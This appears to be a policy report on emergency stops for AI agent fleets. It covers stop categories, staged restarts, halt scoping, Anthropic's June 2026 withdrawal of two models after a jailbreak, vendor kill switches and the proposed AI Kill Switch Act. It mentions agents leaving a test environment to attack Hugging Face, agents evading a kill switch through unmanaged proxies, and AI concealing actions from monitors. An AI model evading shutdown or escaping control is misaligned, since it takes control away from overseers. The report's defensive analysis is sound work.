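Machinery standards distinguish three categories of stop. According to Schneider Electric, a category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on. wenglor's *Stop Category* adds that category 2 may not be used to stop a machine in the event of danger.

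For an agent, category 0 means immediately killing its program and refusing its credentials. Category 1 means blocking new tasks, allowing a few seconds to finish or undo the current step, and then killing the program and refusing its credentials. Category 2 means pausing the agent but leaving its program running and its credentials valid.

Khan's results suggest that a pause is a poor emergency stop for agents too. Five of the six frameworks can pause an agent until a person approves an action, but in all five, another action in the same step could go ahead during the pause. In tests with live models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs.

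Category 1 suits the payment agent. Giving 10,000 agents five seconds each to finish adds at most 14 agent-hours of work, compared with about 100 for the four-wave schedule. Software outside the agent has to enforce the time limit and restrict what the agent can do in the meantime. An agent that is breaking into another company should get no time to finish, because it could use it to continue the attack.

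The operator should choose a category for each kind of agent in advance, as machine builders do through a risk assessment. For some agents, neither emergency category may be right. ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, exempts machines "where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk", according to ANSI. An agent that balances a power grid, for example, might have to hand control to a simpler system before stopping.

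### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able, where appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article does not define a safe state or set a time limit. Deochake presents heartbeats as a way to meet the requirement. Heartbeats limit how long a stop takes, but if a credential expires halfway through a payment, the payment is not left in a safe state.

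As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2, 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Other duties already apply, including one to support AI literacy among staff.

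The amendment exempts machinery from direct application of the AI Act and lets the European Commission add requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation instead, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. Since 2018, the EU has required trading firms to be able to cancel all their orders at once, so an agent that trades may need a working kill switch well before Article 14 takes effect.

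### Restarting in stages

Operators can nearly always restart a fleet in stages, even if they had to stop it all at once, because stopped agents do no further harm. The only loss from waiting is the work the agents would have done. A lost message is also less dangerous during a restart than during a halt, since an agent that misses a "resume" command stays stopped.

The cost rule used earlier for halts also applies to restarts. Suppose 10,000 agents each do $20 of useful work an hour, so keeping them stopped costs $200,000 an hour. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance the problem isn't fixed, that restarting all the agents would then do $10 million of damage, and that a canary would have an 80% chance of revealing the problem. The canary is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $10 million, or $400,000, which justifies waiting up to two hours.

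That time lets engineers restart 1% of the agents and watch for the original misbehavior and new faults before widening the group. They can begin with agents that only read data. If agents depend on one another, the first group should be a complete team.

Each agent should get new credentials, because someone may have copied the old ones. The operator also has to check queued work. Zhou and Zhang note that a changed contact or a withdrawn approval can make a queued message invalid. An agent that resumes without checking could send it anyway.

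The restart also needs a rate limit, because many simultaneous requests could overload shared systems, as happened at Google Cloud in June 2025. Restarting one million agents evenly over ten minutes means starting about 1,700 a second.

Waiting is harder to justify when the halt itself does damage. If hospital agents stop ordering medicine, the harm may grow every hour, and staff may have to place the orders themselves while a small group of agents restarts. After a false halt, the restart stages can be short because the agents were never dangerous, but engineers still have to check that they restart correctly.

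### When each operator decides for itself

The discussion so far assumes that one operator controls the whole fleet. In an open network, many companies run agents that deal with one another, and each company can ignore a halt signal. Even the CAEP standard is for "cooperating" senders and receivers.

If the operators of 60% of the agents obey halt signals, a defective halt can directly damage only those agents. The others keep working and may be able to help repair the damage. But when a halt is necessary, the other 40% keep running, and they may include the agents causing the harm.

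A halt can end an outbreak that spreads from agent to agent even if some agents keep running. Suppose each misbehaving agent passes the behavior to R others, and a random share of all agents halts, so that they neither spread the behavior nor pick it up. The outbreak shrinks if that share is greater than 1 − 1/R. The *Share-Borne AI Virus* study found early values of R between 1.3 and 2.1, so a halt would have to stop more than 23% of agents at the low end and more than 52% at the high end. The required share is higher if the agents with the most contacts keep running.

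Operators have reasons not to obey a halt immediately. An operator that obeys loses its own agents' work, while much of the benefit may go to other companies. It may also reasonably wait to see whether the halt breaks anyone else's systems. These delays produce a kind of unplanned staged rollout, but if every operator waits for another to go first, nobody stops.

Sometimes an intermediary company doesn't pass the signal on. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 gateways with intermediaries that withheld 20% of revocations. When gateways relied on polling a log, each let through about 50 calls after the revocation. A push backed by a second, independent route reduced this to about one. With half of the revocations withheld, the second route still kept the number below two but needed more messages than the researchers had budgeted for. A second route can't help if the gateway's own operator refuses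 to act.

Other companies can still refuse to deal with that operator's agents. A bank can reject their payments, and a model provider can stop answering their requests, but both need to hear about the problem quickly. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes how attackers used credentials stolen from Salesloft's Drift chat agent to expose more than 700 companies in ten days, while each service checked credentials on its own.

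The sender of a halt may also be unable to tell which agents obeyed. Zhu and Wang's protocol reports the result as "indeterminate" if an outside service offers no reliable way to check, and it never treats a timeout as success. Other companies should assume that an operator's agents are still running until the operator can show that they have stopped.

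## How much should one halt command be able to stop?

An operator can limit the damage from a defective halt by sending it to fewer agents instead of sending it more slowly. A command that stops one agent can break only that agent and whatever depends on it, so the operator can usually send it immediately.

In the earlier cost example, a defective halt of all 10,000 agents would do $50 million of damage, and a canary was worth $400,000. Suppose instead that three agents cause all the harm and the operator halts only those three. If damage from a defect is proportional to the number of agents stopped, the canary is now worth $120. At $10,000 of harm a minute, a canary that delays the halt by even one second costs more than it saves.

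A halt command may stop too many agents because the code that selects its targets is faulty. In February 2026, a Cloudflare cleanup task selected every address block instead of only those awaiting deletion. The software that sends a halt should therefore count the matching agents first and refuse a single-agent command that matches more than one.

### Choosing the target

Each kind of target suits a different problem and can leave something dangerous running.

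| Target | When it fits | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| One session | A single task has gone wrong | Other sessions with the same fault |
| One agent | An attacker has taken control of it | Its copies and sub-agents |
| One tool | Several agents are misusing the same service | Agents that reach the service another way |
| One model version | The model itself misbehaves | Related versions with the same flaw |
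| One customer | Someone has stolen the customer's account | The thief's other accounts |
| One region | The danger or the legal order is local | Agents that act there from servers elsewhere |

Some of these targets are larger than they look. Turning off a tool that every agent needs can stop most of the fleet's work. A single Claude session can also include hundreds of sub-agents running in parallel, through a feature Anthropic introduced in May 2026. If the halt stops only the main agent, the sub-agents may keep running.

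Finding every agent that needs to be halted is hard. If 50 agents take part in an attack and responders have a 95% chance of identifying each one, they have about an 8% chance of finding all 50. Even halting a whole model family can miss a copy, as OpenAI learned in July 2026 when a leftover one kept running.

When responders can't tell exactly which agents are dangerous, they can halt a group that contains them. Let q be the share of the group that is dangerous, L the harm one dangerous agent would do while responders investigate, and W the value of the work lost by stopping one harmless agent. Halting the group pays when

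q × L > (1 − q) × W

Suppose the investigation takes an hour. In that time, a dangerous agent would do $10,000 of harm and a harmless one would do $20 of useful work. If three agents in a fleet of 10,000 are dangerous, halting the whole fleet prevents $30,000 of harm but loses about $200,000 of work. If responders know that the three are among 500 agents running the same model version, halting only that version prevents the same harm and loses about $10,000 of work. But if each dangerous agent could do $100,000 of harm, halting the whole fleet would also be worthwhile, because it could prevent $300,000 of harm.

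This calculation assumes that the halt works and that the agents don't depend on one another. It also leaves out harm that spreads, and such harm strengthens the case for a wide halt. Responders can change the scope as they learn more, for example by stopping three known agents immediately and the rest of their version later. The second command has a larger blast radius, so testing it on a canary first matters more.

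### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and withdrew both worldwide that same month. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for cyber defense. After the release, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

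On June 12 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

Blocking only users outside the United States would not have been enough, because under the "deemed export" standard, giving a foreign national access to the models inside the country also counts as exporting them (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore disabled both models for everyone but kept all its other models available.

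The withdrawal took several hours. Anthropic's status page announced it at 8:50 p.m. Eastern, according to a copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). But Willison (2026), a software developer, used a script to send Fable 5 a short message about once a minute and still got answers until almost 9:58 p.m. The first failed request came at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Anthropic also had to ask Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

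Anthropic did not explain in its June 12 and June 30 announcements what happened to running sessions or automated work. Willison's script received an error message saying that Fable 5 was not available and recommending Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model. An agent in the middle of a task would probably have received the same error at its next model call. Its program might then have given up, kept retrying or switched to Opus 4.8.

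### How the models came back

The government first restored access by organization. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had to check whether an organization was approved, but not the nationality of each user. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained restricted.

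Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products worldwide on July 1, more than 18 days after the suspension. Anthropic promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as quickly as possible, and was still working with the government to give its other partners access to Mythos 5. The restart was gradual, but the order in which users regained access depended on government approval rather than the results of a canary test.

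Anthropic also added a classifier, an automatic filter that it says blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases. But the filter also increases the number of harmless coding requests that get blocked.

On July 1, Anthropic began letting administrators at business customers control which models each user can access, according to its *Release notes* (2026). Anthropic did not connect this feature to the suspension, but an employer that already knew which staff an order covered could use such a control to cut off only those staff. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Such checks would make a future halt more precise but would require companies to collect more personal information.

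### Was the halt necessary?

The administration argued that the jailbreak threatened national security and that Anthropic had refused to deal with it. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government had first tried to get the company to pause the release. White House adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

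Anthropic replied that the jailbreak exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. In one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. The company argued that recalling models for such narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no warning before setting a 90-minute deadline.

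This was a false halt if Anthropic was right. If the administration was right, the halt was necessary, but it still cut off US citizens whom the order allowed to use the models. Trying the withdrawal on a canary first could not have shown which side was right.

### Kill switches with adjustable scope

Several companies sell kill switches that can stop one agent without stopping the rest. What follows is the makers' own account of their products.

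MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch can stop anything from one request to a customer's whole account. In another description, MuleSoft lists three levels: pausing a session while preserving its state, freezing one type of agent, and halting the entire fleet by denying everything. MuleSoft promises to stop agents "in seconds". It argues that on most platforms the only alternative is to shut down the runtime, the shared software the agents run on, which takes several minutes and also stops healthy agents.

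MuleSoft says the switch can be this precise because every agent has a verified identity. But if a customer let ten agents share one identity, the switch might not be able to stop one without stopping the other nine.

The switch also has a limited reach. According to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, customers have to apply it to each model proxy, an intermediary that carries agents' requests to a model. The switch works only on gateways that customers manage themselves. An agent could presumably avoid it by using a proxy that an administrator had forgotten or by contacting a model directly.

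The identity company Okta has a manual kill switch for AI agents. To prevent an agent from getting new access tokens, an administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server that issues the tokens. If the administrator forgets one of these, the halt may be too narrow. If other agents use the same authorization server, disabling it may also stop them from getting new tokens, which would make the halt too wide.

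ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes an automatic switch for a single problem, in which an agent's trigger keeps activating on the same records. To prevent unnecessary costs, the system disables the agent once the activations pass a limit. A false halt would stop only that agent.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. They cited that attack and the June suspension of Anthropic's models, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, so work on the bill began before OpenAI's disclosure.

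That U.S. House of Representatives bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting affiliates. Systems offered only for personal, academic or noncommercial use are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

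The revenue threshold would leave out many smaller companies that run copies of openly published models. An order to the original developer would not stop those copies. When updating the definitions, the secretary would have to consider how developers distribute their models, but the government would still need to find each company running a copy.

The bill would require a covered company to be able to stop its system from producing output, cut off users' access and shut the system down. The company would also have to be able to suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that posed a risk. The bill would therefore require some ability to halt by target, but it does not mention nationality or region.

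Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that companies would also have to be able to throttle their systems (slow them or limit their use). But the bill's July 13 text only requires the secretary to consider mandating this. Throttling is part of a "graduated" framework that also includes disabling a single capability or moving essential work to a backup system. The secretary would have to consider the risk that such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

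### When the government could order a halt

The secretary could order a halt after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- Someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system's unintended behavior killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
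- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. This could exclude the incident the sponsors cited, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could still argue that the exception applied.

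The jailbreak that led to the June order probably would not have qualified either. Researchers used Fable 5 to find software flaws, and neither side reported that the model had escaped control or caused deaths or large losses. The secretary can also use the power only after an incident, whereas the June order was meant to prevent one.

Companies could face civil penalties of up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and the secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. The order would stay in force during both appeals, so a false halt could last a week before the appeal to the secretary ended.

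### Would it require tests or allow stages?

The bill does not require companies to test their shutdown capability. The government would check whether a company had carried out an order, but by then the emergency would have begun. The government would also have to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days of the law taking effect, and these could recommend tests.

Another provision weakens the incentive to test by excusing a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. This is sensible for a fault found in a drill, because it lets companies look for problems without risking a fine. But it makes no exception for emergencies, so a company whose kill switch failed when it was needed might escape a penalty by repairing it in time. Requiring regular drills, and limiting the 30-day allowance to faults found in them, would fix this.

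Companies could probably still halt their systems in stages. The secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and the bill sets no time limit for the halt itself. A halt staged over one minute would probably comply unless the order demanded an immediate stop. The bill's graduated framework covers how severe a measure is but not how many users receive it first. Even a mild measure such as throttling could cause widespread damage if it was defective and reached every user at once.

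### The case for the bill and the case against it

In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argued that AI systems must have a kill switch and that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" to use it. Supporters quoted there said that no law guarantees that AI companies can shut down their most powerful systems. One supporter also argued that companies able to stop their agents would release products faster and win more customers.

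TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the concern that businesses could suddenly lose a system they depend on. The bill would require companies to tell users about a shutdown where practicable, but notice would do little to help a business that has no backup. The graduated framework could help by moving essential work to an earlier model, as Anthropic did when it directed Fable 5 users to Opus 4.8, but the secretary could decide not to require it.

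Another objection comes from the debate over the June order. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where the government can monitor physical goods. This is less of a problem for the Kill Switch Act, because the companies it covers can cut off the access they provide to their systems. The objection is stronger for published models, which anyone can copy.

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the June order as an attempt to punish Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the administration. A shutdown law could invite the same suspicion. The bill offers some protection by requiring a finding that an incident has occurred, a report to Congress and a chance of court review. But the secretary would make that finding, and the unintended-goal trigger is broad enough to cover minor misbehavior. In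 June, Anthropic itself supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided the government followed a transparent and fair process set out in law.

The bill is H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives. According to PolicyRisk, it had gained more cosponsors from both parties by October 5. PolicyRisk listed no roll-call votes on it.
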